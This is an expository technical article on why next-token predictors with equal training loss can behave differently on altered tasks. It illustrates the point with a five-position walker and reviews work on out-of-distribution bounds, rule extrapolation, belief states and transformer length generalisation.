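# How next-token predictors generalise when a task is slightly altered

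## Prediction, memorisation and what counts as an altered task

A next-token predictor is a model that takes a sequence of symbols and gives a probability for each symbol that could come next. The symbols, or tokens, may be pieces of words, moves in a board game or turns at street corners. Large language models begin their training as next-token predictors, and researchers also train much smaller ones on games and taxi routes, where they can check every answer. These models often make almost no errors on data like their training data. When the task changes slightly, such as when a road is closed or a game starts from an odd position, some still predict well while others fail badly. The difference comes from what each model learned, since models can learn different things and still predict equally well on familiar data.

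### Training on the next token

Any probability distribution over sequences factors into next-token probabilities, by the chain rule:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=P(x_1)\,P(x_2\mid x_1)\cdots P(x_n\mid x_1,\dots,x_{n-1})$$

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, note that a sufficiently powerful next-token predictor can represent any distribution over sequences. Training fits the next-token probabilities one at a time. The model receives the true beginning of a sequence and outputs a probability for each possible next token. The penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. With logarithms to base 2, the penalty is one bit if that probability was one half, two bits if it was a quarter, and zero if it was one. The average penalty is the cross-entropy loss, which contains no term for maps, boards or rules. Training adjusts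 the model's parameters in many small steps to lower this loss.

During generation, the model picks a token, appends it, and takes the lengthened sequence as its next input, so its own mistakes become part of what it has to continue. Bachmann and Nagarajan calculate that a 1% chance of error at each token gives about an 86% chance of at least one error in 200 tokens. A single error can leave the model continuing a sequence unlike any in its training data.

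Most models in this field are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector for each position in the sequence, called the residual stream, and every layer reads this vector and adds to it. Attention layers bring in a weighted average of information from all earlier positions. Other layers process each position separately, and a last step turns the final vector into next-token probabilities.

### Three predictors for one walker

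In this example, a walker moves along a line of five positions, numbered 1 to 5. It starts at 1 and emits one token per step: left, right or stay. Left is illegal at 1 and right is illegal at 5. If an illegal move is forced, the walker stays where it is. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained networks on nearly the same world, but their walkers chose at random among the legal moves. The walker here instead heads for the far end, turns there and heads back, tossing a fair coin at each step to decide whether to move or stay. The training walks are ten tokens long.

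The state of such a world is whatever fixes what may come next, and here that is the position. It has to cover more than the next token. Positions 2 and 3 allow the same next moves, but three rights in a row are legal only from 2, so they are different states. (Predicting the walker's habit also takes its heading, which the last move other than a stay reveals.)

The habit produces 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely walks, out of 14,411 that the rules allow. The best possible predictor gives "stay" and the onward move a probability of one half each, for a loss of one bit per token. At least three very different programs make exactly these predictions.

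One predictor is a lookup table with 1,023 rows, one for each history of zero to nine tokens. Each row holds the continuations that followed that history in training. This is memorisation, which means reproducing continuations from the training data without a rule that covers new ones.

Another, which might be called the run rule, is to keep going in the direction of the last move that was not a stay, and to turn round after four moves in that direction. It is a heuristic, a rule of thumb that gives right answers on common inputs without tracking the state in general.

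The third program is a counter that starts at 1, adds one for every right, subtracts one for every left, and turns when the total reaches 5 or 1. Attention is well suited to this kind of sum. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) describes small transformers trained on walks over a two-dimensional grid. Their first attention layer averaged the past moves almost evenly and represented opposite moves as opposite vectors, so the average was the walker's displacement divided by the number of steps.

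The usual check on a trained model is a held-out test, which uses new sequences from the training distribution (the probability distribution that supplied the training data). All three programs pass it perfectly. In *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models*, Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) call test data out of distribution (OOD) when it has vanishing probability under the training distribution, and they acknowledge that even defining this is not obvious for complex real-world data. It is easy for the walker, where any ten-token walk outside the 1,024 is OOD, including more than 13,000 legal ones.

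A lookup table can pass the held-out test only because the example is so small. At a hundred tokens the habit allows 2¹⁰⁰ walks, about 10³⁰, which is far more than any training set could contain. Real games also have too many possible sequences to memorise. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) removed one of the four opening moves of the board game Othello from a network's training data, a quarter of all possible games, and the network's top prediction was still illegal only 0.02% of the time. Wholesale memorisation is therefore rarely a good explanation of a model's success in domains like these, and the serious alternative to state tracking is that the model uses heuristics.

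### Five ways to alter the task

The mildest alteration keeps the rules the same but supplies a legal input that was rare or absent in training. Detours are the standard example. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) replaced some of a taxi-route model's turns with other legal turns. If the walker turns back at position 3, the history reads right, right, left, left. The lookup table fails after the third token because it has no row for the history up to that point. The run rule gives a sensible answer there but fails one token later. The walker is then back at 1, but the rule has counted only two lefts, so it puts half its probability on a step off the line. The counter computes the position as 1 + 2 − 2 = 1 and answers correctly.

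An input may also be impossible under the rules, not just uncommon, such as an Othello board that no legal game reaches. Li and colleagues tested such boards by writing them into the network's internal activations. An equivalent for the walker is a history that opens with an illegal left, followed by four rights. The wall blocks the left, so the walker ends at 5. The counter arrives at 4 and puts half its probability on another right, which is its first failure. A counter that stopped at the wall would have been correct, but the two counters agree on every legal walk, so no amount of legal training data favours one over the other. The run rule gets this case right because four rights mean "turn round" whatever came before, so a more general method does not do better on every altered input.

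Then there are changed rules. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, built variants of Othello with the same board and the same move tokens but different rules for which discs flip, so that one list of moves can lead to different positions. The walker's version might join the ends of the line, so that a right from 5 leads to 1 and the walker never needs to turn. All three programs go wrong at the fifth right. It would be unfair to hold this against the counter, though, because nothing in the first four moves gives the change away. A test of this sort is informative only if the model gets the new rule somehow: in a description, in examples, or in further training. (Chawla and colleagues trained their networks on games from the variants.)

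Some alterations lengthen the input or rearrange familiar pieces without changing the rules. If the programs are given a hundred tokens instead of ten, the lookup table has no rows beyond the tenth. The run rule and the counter, as written, can continue indefinitely, but a network that approximates a counter may not. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, trained transformers to report whether the number of ones so far was odd or even. Accuracy fell on counts that were rare in training and dropped sharply on longer sequences. Their likely explanation is that the network adds up the ones correctly but has no learned answer for an unfamiliar total. The grid walkers' code may have the same weakness, because converting displacement per step back into a position requires the number of steps. The study did not test longer walks.

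The last alteration keeps the inputs the same but poses a new question about the same world, such as whether the walker is at position 4 or 5. A next-token predictor has no output for this, so researchers usually turn to fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model, often on a small dataset. Vafa and colleagues, who built the five-position world, tested their networks this way, with new labels for the positions. If a model works like the counter, a few examples could suffice, since the answer is a threshold on a number it already has. The run rule needs two separate conditions: at least three rights in the current run, or exactly one left. The lookup table needs a separate answer for each history.

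### Looking for the state inside a model

Researchers can gather evidence from a model's internals as well as its outputs. A probe is a small model trained to read some quantity, such as the board or the walker's position, from another model's internal activations. An intervention is an edit to those activations to see whether the output changes as predicted. With the counter, researchers could overwrite a total of 2 with a 5 and check whether the favoured move switches from right to left.

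A probe alone can mislead. On ordinary walks, a run of *k* rights puts the walker at 1 + *k*, and a run of *k* lefts puts it at 5 − *k*. A probe reading the run rule's memory would therefore recover the position perfectly on ordinary walks, but not on walks that turn back early.

Whether the run rule contains a model of the line depends on which of the many definitions of "world model" is used. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) finds the term applied to learned simulators, video generators and models that jointly predict observations and actions, among other things. Zhu's own definition covers any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decisions. In their taxi study, Vafa and colleagues judge a model only by its outputs, and count it as having recovered its world if it can generate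 every valid sequence and no invalid one.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) point out in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* that a program could predict tic-tac-toe perfectly from a table of move sequences, and that it seems unhelpful to say such a program has a model of the game. On their definition, a network contains a world model if some simple function, such as a linear one, maps its activations to a simplified version of the world's state. To exclude trivial cases, they also require that no equally simple function can extract the same state from the raw input or from the output. For a causal world model, some aspect of the output must also depend on the representation in a predictable way.

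From here on, "world model" means an internal representation that the model uses to predict and from which one can recover the state. This is close to the causal world model of Li and colleagues, but omits their conditions for excluding trivial cases. By this definition, the counter has a world model and the lookup table does not. The counter would also fail under their condition on raw inputs, because in this simple five-position example, adding the rights and subtracting the lefts is already a linear function of the input. The run rule has a world model only on ordinary walks, much like what the same paper calls a local world model, which operates only in part of the world's states.

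### Mixtures

So tracking the state is a matter of degree. Every layer of a transformer adds to the same residual stream, so several mechanisms can contribute to one prediction. Suppose a network contains both the run rule and the counter. After right, right, left, left, the run rule adds 3 to the log-odds of left over right, and the counter subtracts 2. The net is 1 in favour of left, so the illegal move gets about 73% of the probability that the two moves share. On ordinary walks both mechanisms favour the same move, their contributions add up to 5, and the correct move gets over 99%. Testing only ordinary walks would therefore not reveal the conflict. If the training data included more early turns, the balance could shift gradually towards the counter.

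Li and colleagues think that many networks may combine a world model with heuristics in this way, and they cite studies of the Othello network that found brittle heuristics alongside its internal board. The mixture can also change during training. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) follows a transformer trained on sequences from a limited set of Markov chains, random processes in which the next symbol depends only on the current one. It compares the network's predictions with those of four strategies, two that rely on the chains in the training set and two that work for any chain. The closest match depended on the length of training and the number of chains. With enough chains, the network skipped memorisation and moved abruptly to the best general strategy.

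## Why low prediction error does not settle behaviour outside the training data

The walker's three predictors had exactly the same loss on ordinary walks, but each failed on different altered walks. The problem extends beyond this toy example. Theorems about learning show that a low loss closely constrains what a model does on data like its training data but leaves much of its behaviour on other data undetermined.

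### Guarantees for familiar data

Learning theory explains success on unseen data with generalisation bounds, which are theorems stating that, with high probability, the error on new data is at most the error on the training data plus a penalty. The penalty grows with the richness of the set of functions the learner can choose from and shrinks with the number of training examples. If the examples are a random sample, then, as in an opinion poll, a function's average error on them is close to its average error over the whole distribution. With enough examples, this holds for every function in the set at once.

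The usual generalisation bounds give little information about data from a distribution other than the training one. A recent example, *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (Kong, Dexheimer and Schmidt-Hieber, 2026), models text as a collection of documents, each with its own hidden context, and bounds the average gap between a transformer's next-token probabilities and the true ones. The bound depends on the size of the network, the size of the vocabulary, and the number and length of the documents. The test documents come from the same distribution as the training documents. For the walker, a guarantee of this type would concern an average over the 1,024 habitual walks. The 13,000 or so other legal walks have weight zero in that average, so a model could fail on all of them without violating the bound.

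### When the test data come from elsewhere

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out what one can still guarantee when the two distributions differ. Their setting is simpler than next-token prediction because a function *h* outputs only yes or no for each input. The function is trained on a source distribution *S* and tested on a target distribution *T*. Its errors ε_S(*h*) and ε_T(*h*) are the shares of wrong answers on each.

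Their first bound is the sum of the source error, a measure of how far apart *S* and *T* are, and a term for any change in the correct answers. The measure is twice the largest difference between the probabilities that *S* and *T* give to the same set of inputs. If the distributions do not overlap at all, the measure equals 2, so the bound is at least 200% and tells us nothing, because an error rate cannot exceed 100%.

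Their main bound is tighter. Leaving out a term for sampling error, it reads

$$\varepsilon_T(h)\;\le\;\varepsilon_S(h)+\tfrac12\,d_{H\Delta H}(S,T)+\lambda$$

Here *H* is the set of functions the learner can choose from, and λ is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single function in *H* achieves. The middle term compares how often two functions in *H* disagree on *S* with how often they disagree on *T*. The largest difference between these two rates, over all pairs of functions in *H*, is half the divergence.

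Let *h*\* be the best joint function. On the target, the error rate of *h* is at most the error rate of *h*\* plus the rate at which the two disagree. Their disagreement rate on the target is at most their disagreement rate on the source plus the gap. On the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their error rates. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

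Because the middle term counts only differences that matter to functions in *H*, it can be small even when the inputs look quite different. Ben-David and colleagues have in mind cases like a spam filter moved to a new user, who gets different email but mostly agrees about what spam is. The bound is much less useful for altered tasks, as the walker example shows. Let *H* contain only the run rule and the counter, and let the question be whether the next move, ignoring stays, will be a left. The two programs always agree on ordinary walks. Now let the target consist of the single history right, right, left, left, where the run rule answers yes and the counter answers no. The gap is 1 because they disagree on the whole target. Both programs have a source error of 0, and λ is also 0 because the counter is right everywhere. The bound on target error is therefore 0 + 1 + 0 = 1 for both programs,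 so it does not rule out either one getting every answer wrong.

The bound cannot be smaller because it has to cover both programs, and the run rule gets every target answer wrong. Since the counter gets them all right, a large bound means only that the theorem does not distinguish the two programs, not that a model will fail. A transformer can represent a vast number of such pairs, and when the altered inputs barely overlap with the training data, the middle term is likely to be close to its maximum.

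Changing the rules, such as by joining the ends of the walker's line, raises λ instead, because no single function of the moves is correct in both worlds. Even a small divergence then does not guarantee low error in the changed world, as *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) also points out.

### Prompts that never occur

One can also start from the loss and ask which behaviour it determines. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, do this for next-token predictors. The cross-entropy loss of a whole sequence equals a fixed amount that no model can avoid plus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the training distribution *p* and the model's distribution *q*:

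$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_x p(x)\,\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

The sum runs over sequences *x* and weights each one by its probability under *p*. If a prompt has probability zero under *p*, every sequence that begins with it also has probability zero and drops out of the sum. The training distribution does not define a correct continuation of that prompt, since the conditional probability would be zero divided by zero. The network still outputs next-token probabilities for the prompt, as it does for any input, but these could take any values without changing the KL divergence.

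Two models can both reach the lowest possible loss on training and held-out data and still make different predictions for every prompt outside the training distribution. Statisticians call behaviour on these prompts non-identifiable, because even unlimited data from the training distribution would not determine it. This differs from overfitting, which more data of the same kind would fix.

Reizinger and colleagues work with strings made of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as ab, aabb and aaabbb. Two rules together define this language:

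- R1: the number of a's equals the number of b's.
- R2: no a comes after a b.

The prompt abaa already breaks R2, so it has probability zero in training. The string can still satisfy R1, because adding two b's would give abaabb, with three of each letter. A model that does this has extrapolated R1. Another model might end the string at once or add a fourth a. How a model continues this prompt has no effect on its training loss.

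They trained a small five-layer transformer on every string of the language up to 256 symbols long. They then tested it on all eight-symbol prompts that no continuation could turn into a legal string. Over 20 training runs from different random starting points, the transformer satisfied R1 on an average of 43.7% of these prompts, with a range of 33.9% to 62.9% across runs.

Two further sets of models had an extra loss term on impossible prompts during training. In the first set, the extra examples always ended with equal counts, and the models satisfied R1 83% of the time. In the second, the counts were always off by one, and the models scored 0% in every run. The validation losses were 0.0215 for ordinary training, 0.0199 for the first set and 0.0223 for the second. These differences are too small to show that the second set always fails R1 and the first mostly satisfies it.

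Reizinger and colleagues compare the transformer's 43.7% with a lenient baseline, an untrained network that scores zero. A model that ended every string immediately would score 27.5%, because 251 of the 256 possible prompts of eight symbols cannot begin a string in the language, and 69 of those 251 already contain four a's and four b's. The transformer scores higher than this, so it has some tendency to balance the counts even where the training loss did not require it. Reizinger and colleagues attribute this to inductive bias, the tendency of a learner to prefer some functions over others that fit the data equally well.

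### Prompts that are merely rare

Models near the lowest possible loss can still differ a lot on rare prompts. Hardly any prompt has a probability of exactly zero in a large collection of real text. If every sequence has a positive probability, only one distribution achieves the lowest possible loss, but training only gets near that minimum.

Suppose one sequence in a million begins with a certain prompt, and the right next token has probability 0.99 and a wrong one 0.01. A model that swaps these probabilities is badly wrong whenever the prompt appears, and its expected loss there rises by about 6.5 bits. Averaged over all sequences, the increase is only 0.0000065 bits.

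Reizinger and colleagues prove a result like this for in-context learning, where a model infers a task from examples in its prompt. Their training distribution is a mixture of hidden Markov models, which are random processes that move between unseen states and emit a token at each move. An earlier theorem shows that an ideal predictor for this mixture can infer the task once the prompt holds enough examples. Reizinger and colleagues construct a second predictor that matches the ideal one everywhere except at the answer to a long prompt of examples, where it gives the second most likely token slightly more probability than the right answer. This change adds at most about one bit to the loss when such a prompt occurs, and the probability of such prompts falls exponentially with the number of examples. If each extra example halved that probability, the change would add less than a millionth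 of a bit to the expected loss at twenty examples. A model's loss can therefore be arbitrarily close to the ideal while the model still gives the wrong answer to long enough prompts.

This version of the argument is weaker than the one for impossible prompts, because here the loss does favour the right answer, though only very slightly. More data and longer training could in principle lead the model to give that answer.

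Low prediction error also doesn't determine how a model will respond to fine-tuning. Two sets of parameters can compute exactly the same function, and so have the same loss and behave the same on every prompt, yet respond differently to further training. Even someone who knew all of a model's outputs therefore couldn't tell from them how quickly it would learn to answer a new question. Reizinger and colleagues cite an experiment in which models with equal pre-training loss differed by 10% in accuracy after fine-tuning.

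### The same strings, different architectures

The design of the network may determine what happens on impossible prompts, if the loss does not. Mészáros and colleagues tested this on six small languages, each defined by two rules. Their prompts broke one rule but could still be completed in a way that obeyed the other. They trained transformers, LSTMs (which read one symbol at a time and have a fixed-size memory), a newer LSTM variant called xLSTM, and Mamba, which also has a fixed-size memory. The table gives the percentage of rule-breaking prompts on which each network obeyed the remaining rule. The last column is for a program that picks every token at random.

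| Language | Remaining rule | Transformer | LSTM | xLSTM | Mamba | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with b, even number of a's | even number of a's | 44.5 | 86.2 | 67.9 | 59.1 | 50.0 |
| b's, then an even number of a's | even number of a's | 6.7 | 100 | 100 | 95.9 | 50.0 |
| a's, then as many b's | equal counts | 65.7 | 37.6 | 43.8 | 29.6 | 15.4 |
| a's, then as many b's, then as many c's | equal counts | 18.7 | 6.8 | 11.6 | 9.9 | 0.3 |
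| Nested brackets and parentheses | brackets nest | 98.0 | 54.3 | 68.9 | 64.4 | 12.7 |
| Paired brackets and parentheses | brackets pair up | 98.0 | 100 | 76.7 | 68.4 | 12.7 |

The transformer comes first on three languages and last on two. On the a-then-b language, Mamba's 29.6% is hardly better than stopping at once. (A linear model in the same study did stop at once, and scored exactly 27.5%.)

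The transformer followed the even-number rule on only 15.8% of ordinary prompts, so its 6.7% in the second row is not purely a failure to extrapolate. The transformer and the LSTM behaved very differently even on these familiar prompts, despite having almost the same test loss (0.039 and 0.037). Mészáros and colleagues suspect the cause is parity (whether a number is odd or even), a known difficulty for transformers.

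Each figure is the best accuracy a network reached, averaged over five runs, so all the figures are on the high side. That may partly explain why the transformer scores 65.7% here and 43.7% in the earlier experiment. Results also varied a lot between runs. On the a-then-b language, the standard deviation was 16 percentage points for the transformer and 21 for the LSTM, so the order of the LSTM and the xLSTM there is unreliable. But the reversal between the second and third rows is far too large to be noise.

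### What optimal prediction does require

A model that predicts ordinary data perfectly must still retain some information about the past. Shalizi and Crutchfield (2001) describe this information in *Computational Mechanics*. They put two histories in the same causal state if both give the same probabilities for every possible continuation, of any length. One can build the causal states by first grouping histories that share the same probabilities for the next symbol, then splitting those groups wherever the probabilities for the next two symbols differ, then the next three, and so on until nothing splits any more. These states are the smallest summary of the past that predicts as well as the whole past does.

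For the habitual walker, the first stage gives only two groups, one where the next move is right and one where it is left. The final stage gives eight causal states: positions 1 to 4 on the way right and positions 5 to 2 on the way left. A model that kept only the two groups could predict the next token correctly, but it could not predict when the walker would turn.

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether transformers trained only to predict the next token keep the finer distinctions, using networks trained on data from hidden Markov models. An ideal observer of such a model holds a belief state, which is a probability for each hidden state given the tokens so far, and updates it with every new token. Once the observer has synchronised with the process, its belief states correspond to the causal states. With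 three hidden states, each belief is a point in a triangle, and for a process called Mess3, these points should in theory form a fractal. Shai and colleagues fitted a linear map from the transformer's 64-dimensional residual stream to the triangle and found the fractal. It emerged gradually during training and disappeared when they shuffled which belief belonged to which input.

A more informative example is a process that repeatedly emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the two differ and 0 if they match. For an observer who knows where each group of three begins, the first bit gives no information about the second but is needed to predict the third. This process has 36 belief states, many of which share the same next-token probabilities. The distances between the transformer's internal representations matched the distances between belief states closely (R² = 0.95) and the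 distances between next-token probabilities poorly (R² = 0.31). So the network represented more information than it needed to predict the next token. This information was spread across the layers, with no single layer holding all of it, and the last layer had lost many of the distinctions between belief states.

These were tiny processes, with three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. Shai and colleagues also did not test whether the networks used the belief states to predict.

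Even keeping and using the full causal state would not settle what a network does on altered inputs. The run rule stores a direction and a count from 0 to 3. On ordinary walks, these eight combinations match the eight causal states one to one, so the rule has exactly the memory that optimal prediction requires. It still fails after an early turn, because the causal states come from the training distribution, which does not determine how the memory should change after a move that never occurs in training.

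### Rereading the context

A transformer also may not have to keep the causal state at all. A recurrent network such as an LSTM processes each token once and cannot recover a detail that its memory drops, so to predict perfectly it has to carry everything relevant to the future. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that this implication is "much less obvious" for transformers. A transformer can access all the earlier tokens whenever it makes a prediction, so it could recompute what it needs each time.

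*The Belief State Transformer* (Hu, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) defines a belief state as a vector that is enough, on its own, to generate the whole future with the right probabilities. The paper proves that a model can predict the next token perfectly even if the final vector, from which it computes its output, is not a belief state. For the walker, the final vector could hold only whether "right" or "left" comes next.

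A model trained to predict several future tokens, each separately, can also fail to distinguish histories that lead to different futures. Suppose one history leads to 00 or 11 with equal probability, and another leads to 01 or 10 with equal probability. In both cases, each future token on its own is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the model could treat the two histories as the same. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar et al., 2025) proves that a different addition to next-token training prevents this. If the model must also be able to predict its own next final vector from the current one and the next token, then the current vector has to contain enough information to predict the whole future, because one can read off a token, update the vector, and repeat until the sequence ends.

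The theorem of Hu and colleagues shows only that a perfect predictor without a belief state in its final vector can exist. This is consistent with Shai and colleagues' finding that the last layer had lost distinctions that the layers together still held. The way attention works is also consistent with the theorem. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) derives the belief that results if the network adds up separate contributions from each past token in parallel, whereas an ideal observer would revise one belief step by step.

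Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, tested the rereading argument more directly. Their transformers predict the next frame of a simple world of two discs drifting across a plane, shown as a single row of pixels. (The frames are numbers, not tokens, but the training is otherwise similar.) In one test they overwrote the network's internal activations to move a disc to a new place, then scored predictions from −1 (matching the world without the change) to +1 (matching the world with it). The next frame scored +0.61, but the one after it scored −0.63. The network had reread the original frames, in which the disc was on its old path, and its prediction moved back toward that path. When Brodjian and colleagues rewrote the earlier frames to agree with the new position, the change lasted.

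The next experiment prevented the network from rereading the history. The viewpoint changed with every frame, and the network received the next viewpoint only after it had read the current frame. The predicting step could attend just one step back, so whatever the network had stored there had to work for any viewpoint. With eight-pixel frames, edits to the discs' positions along directions found by a linear probe scored +0.55, compared with +0.21 in the ordinary version. When the predicting step could read the whole history again, the score fell to −0.79. With 128-pixel frames the restriction helped less, raising the score from −0.02 to +0.20. This is one small artificial world, and edit scores are an indirect measure of what a network stores. But the comparison with full attention isolates the effect of rereading, and the result matches what the rereading argument implies.

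### What is left to inductive bias

If neither the loss nor the demands of optimal prediction determine a model's behaviour on impossible prompts, any success there must come from inductive bias. Mészáros and colleagues make this precise by describing an ideal learner. It gives every predictor that a computer program could implement a starting weight of 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for that predictor. It then multiplies each weight by the probability that the predictor assigned to the training data, and predicts the next token by taking the weighted average of all the predictors' predictions.

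In ordinary sequence prediction, the starting weights hardly matter in the long run because the data overwhelm them, but on impossible prompts they still matter however long training continues. If two predictors agree on all possible training data, training never changes the ratio of their weights. A predictor whose program is ten bits shorter starts with 1,024 times the weight of the other and keeps that advantage.

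Nobody can run this learner because K is uncomputable, but it suggests that a preference for simple programs would often produce rule extrapolation. That preference would not always produce the right answer. The walker's counter is presumably a shorter program than the counter that stops at the wall, so the ideal learner would favour it and predict wrongly after an illegal left.

It is less clear whether real transformers have this kind of bias. On the a-then-b language, Mészáros and colleagues found that their transformer at first favoured strings in which the a's come before the b's, whatever the counts, and only later narrowed this to strings with equal counts. They take this as a sign that transformers learn simpler rules first. But a program that checks whether a number is even is very short, and the transformer did badly on both languages that require this check, while the LSTM did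 well. Which rules count as simple evidently depends on the architecture, and the theorems do not account for that.

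## When a learned rule extends to longer or recombined inputs

Research on length generalisation gives the most developed account of which rules are simple for a transformer. Length generalisation means giving correct answers on inputs longer than any in training, such as adding 20-digit numbers after learning addition from 10-digit ones. A related question is whether a model can carry out familiar steps in combinations that did not appear in training.

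### Programs that suit a transformer

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, proposed that transformers tend to learn the shortest program that fits their training data, when programs are written in RASP-L, a language designed around what a transformer can do. RASP-L is a restricted version of an earlier language, RASP. Each line of a program either changes every position separately or gathers information from earlier positions, as attention does, and takes up at most one layer. RASP-L has no loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. A program can compare two positions or step to a neighbouring one, but cannot do other arithmetic on positions, such as finding the middle of the prompt.

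The RASP-Generalization Conjecture is that a transformer will probably generalise to longer inputs if three conditions hold. A single transformer must be able to do the task at every length, a short RASP-L program must exist for the task, and the training data must be varied enough that no shorter program fits the data but fails on other inputs.

Transformers can learn to count in a way that extends to longer sequences. The prompt gives two numbers, say 2 and 5, and the model should write 2, 3, 4, 5 and an end marker. The same program works for any length of count. At each step it looks up the two endpoints, reads the last number written, and either stops or adds one. Transformers trained on counts of up to 50 numbers were almost perfect on counts of 100. The training endpoints ranged from 0 to 155, so training had already covered which number follows which, and only the length was new. When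 all the training counts had the same length, the networks did not generalise at all.

Copying is easier to extend to longer strings when no token repeats. To continue a copy of "a c d b" after writing "a c", the model can find the earlier c and output the token that followed it. But in "a b a a b", the letter a is followed by b, then a, then b, so the model also has to track its position in the string. Zhou and colleagues found that networks trained on strings of up to 40 unique tokens copied strings of 50 perfectly, while networks trained on strings of two repeating tokens failed at longer lengths.

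When Zhou and colleagues tested models on parity, the task of deciding whether a string of bits has an odd or even number of ones, accuracy was no better than chance on inputs five or more tokens longer than the training ones. Updating the answer after each bit takes as many steps as there are bits. Adding up the ones takes a single step but runs into unfamiliar totals, which is the likely cause of the failures that Liu and colleagues saw. Ordinary addition failed in the same way, since it requires matching digits by position and carrying from right to left while writing from left to right.

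The conjecture also led to changes that helped networks handle longer inputs. For parity, the network wrote down the running answer after each 1, so each prediction needed only a single update. With position labels added, most networks trained on more than 35 bits could then handle 50. For addition, similar labels and writing the answer backwards let most networks trained on more than 40 digits add 50-digit numbers with the longest possible carries. When the answer was written forwards, networks with labels could handle such carries only if the training data contained many long carries.

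The conjecture concerns behaviour, and training might never find a short program even if one exists. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) raises this doubt about large networks, which start out as a chaotic mixture of many computations. However, *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) provides some evidence from inside trained networks. It extracted programs from small transformers and found that the models that generalise to longer inputs often run simple RASP programs internally.

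### What the formal theory guarantees

RASP-L has no complete formal definition, which makes it hard to prove that a task lacks a short program. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses a more precise language called C-RASP. Its programs count the earlier positions that meet some condition, add, subtract and compare these counts, and combine the yes-or-no results. Checking whether a string has more ones than zeros takes one comparison. Checking whether the walker on the five-position line has reached 5 also takes one, because on a legal walk it is there exactly when it has moved right four more times than left. Programs can also use position, but only by looking a fixed distance back or by following a repeating pattern such as odd and even positions.

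Their theorem is about an idealised learner. For each length *n*, the learner takes the transformers with room for *n* tokens that match the target on every input of up to *n*/2 tokens, and picks one with a nearly minimal complexity penalty. The penalty covers the number of layers and attention heads, the numerical precision, the size of the weights, and attention that depends on position alone. If a C-RASP program computes the target, then beyond some *n* the chosen transformer is correct on all inputs of up to *n* tokens, twice the training length. This holds because a limit on the penalty leaves only finitely many algorithms, and each wrong one makes a mistake at some length, which rules it out once the training inputs are that long.

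Real training does not cover every short input, fit them all perfectly or minimise this penalty. The theorem also doesn't prove that models must fail on tasks without a C-RASP program. For copying arbitrary strings and for addition, Huang and colleagues show only that the penalty must keep growing with length. If one person has the first half of an input and another has the second, then for any task with a C-RASP program the first person needs to send only a few counts, whose size in bits grows with the logarithm of the length. To copy an arbitrary string of a thousand zeros and ones, the second person needs all thousand bits.

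Parity has no C-RASP program either. Huang and colleagues proved that C-RASP cannot express a task equivalent to the walker's line with only two positions and a wall at each end. In that task, "right" always leads to 2, "left" always leads to 1, and "stay" changes nothing, so the position depends only on the last move that was not a stay. The theory therefore predicts that a counter for legal walks will extend to longer walks, but it makes no such prediction for a counter that stops at walls.

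In their experiments, transformers were trained on lengths up to 50 and tested on lengths 101 to 150. Their successes and failures matched the theory on eight algorithmic tasks and 17 simple formal languages, of which 13 have a C-RASP program and four do not. The researchers chose each network's settings partly by its accuracy at lengths up to 100, so the results show only that some choice of settings generalises, not that a typical one does. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)* (2026) repeated such tests and again found near-perfect accuracy on sorting and majority at the longer lengths. Accuracy on parity was poor even at the training lengths.

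*Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) compares two formal languages, one with strings built from the blocks ab and bbaa, the other with strings built from ab and aabb. The languages have very similar automata, but transformers generalise to longer strings very differently on the two, and no earlier theory explains why.

### How long the training inputs must be

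Huang and colleagues' theorem guarantees success beyond some training length but does not specify that length. In *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) proved that no algorithm can compute a sufficient length in general, even for C-RASP programs with counts nested only two deep or for two-layer transformers. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) had given computable bounds for simpler programs.

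The proof uses polynomial equations in whole numbers. For any such equation, one can write a C-RASP program that accepts a string only if its letter counts encode a solution. Distinguishing this program from one that accepts nothing requires a string that it accepts. If someone could compute a limit on how long that string must be, they could tell whether the equation has a solution by checking every string up to that limit. No algorithm can determine this for all such equations. This is a worst-case result, and the tasks researchers usually test may need far shorter strings. Yang and colleagues also give a computable bound for transformers that round every number to a fixed precision, though it grows exponentially with the size of the program. These transformers are weaker and cannot compute majority for inputs of every length.

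In *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026) worked out the trade-off between the length and number of training strings for the same weaker networks. They imagine an automaton that reads a string and tracks whether the learned network and the target have disagreed yet. The automaton never returns to a state it has left, so it can change state at most *C* times, and the training strings have to be long enough to take it to its last state.

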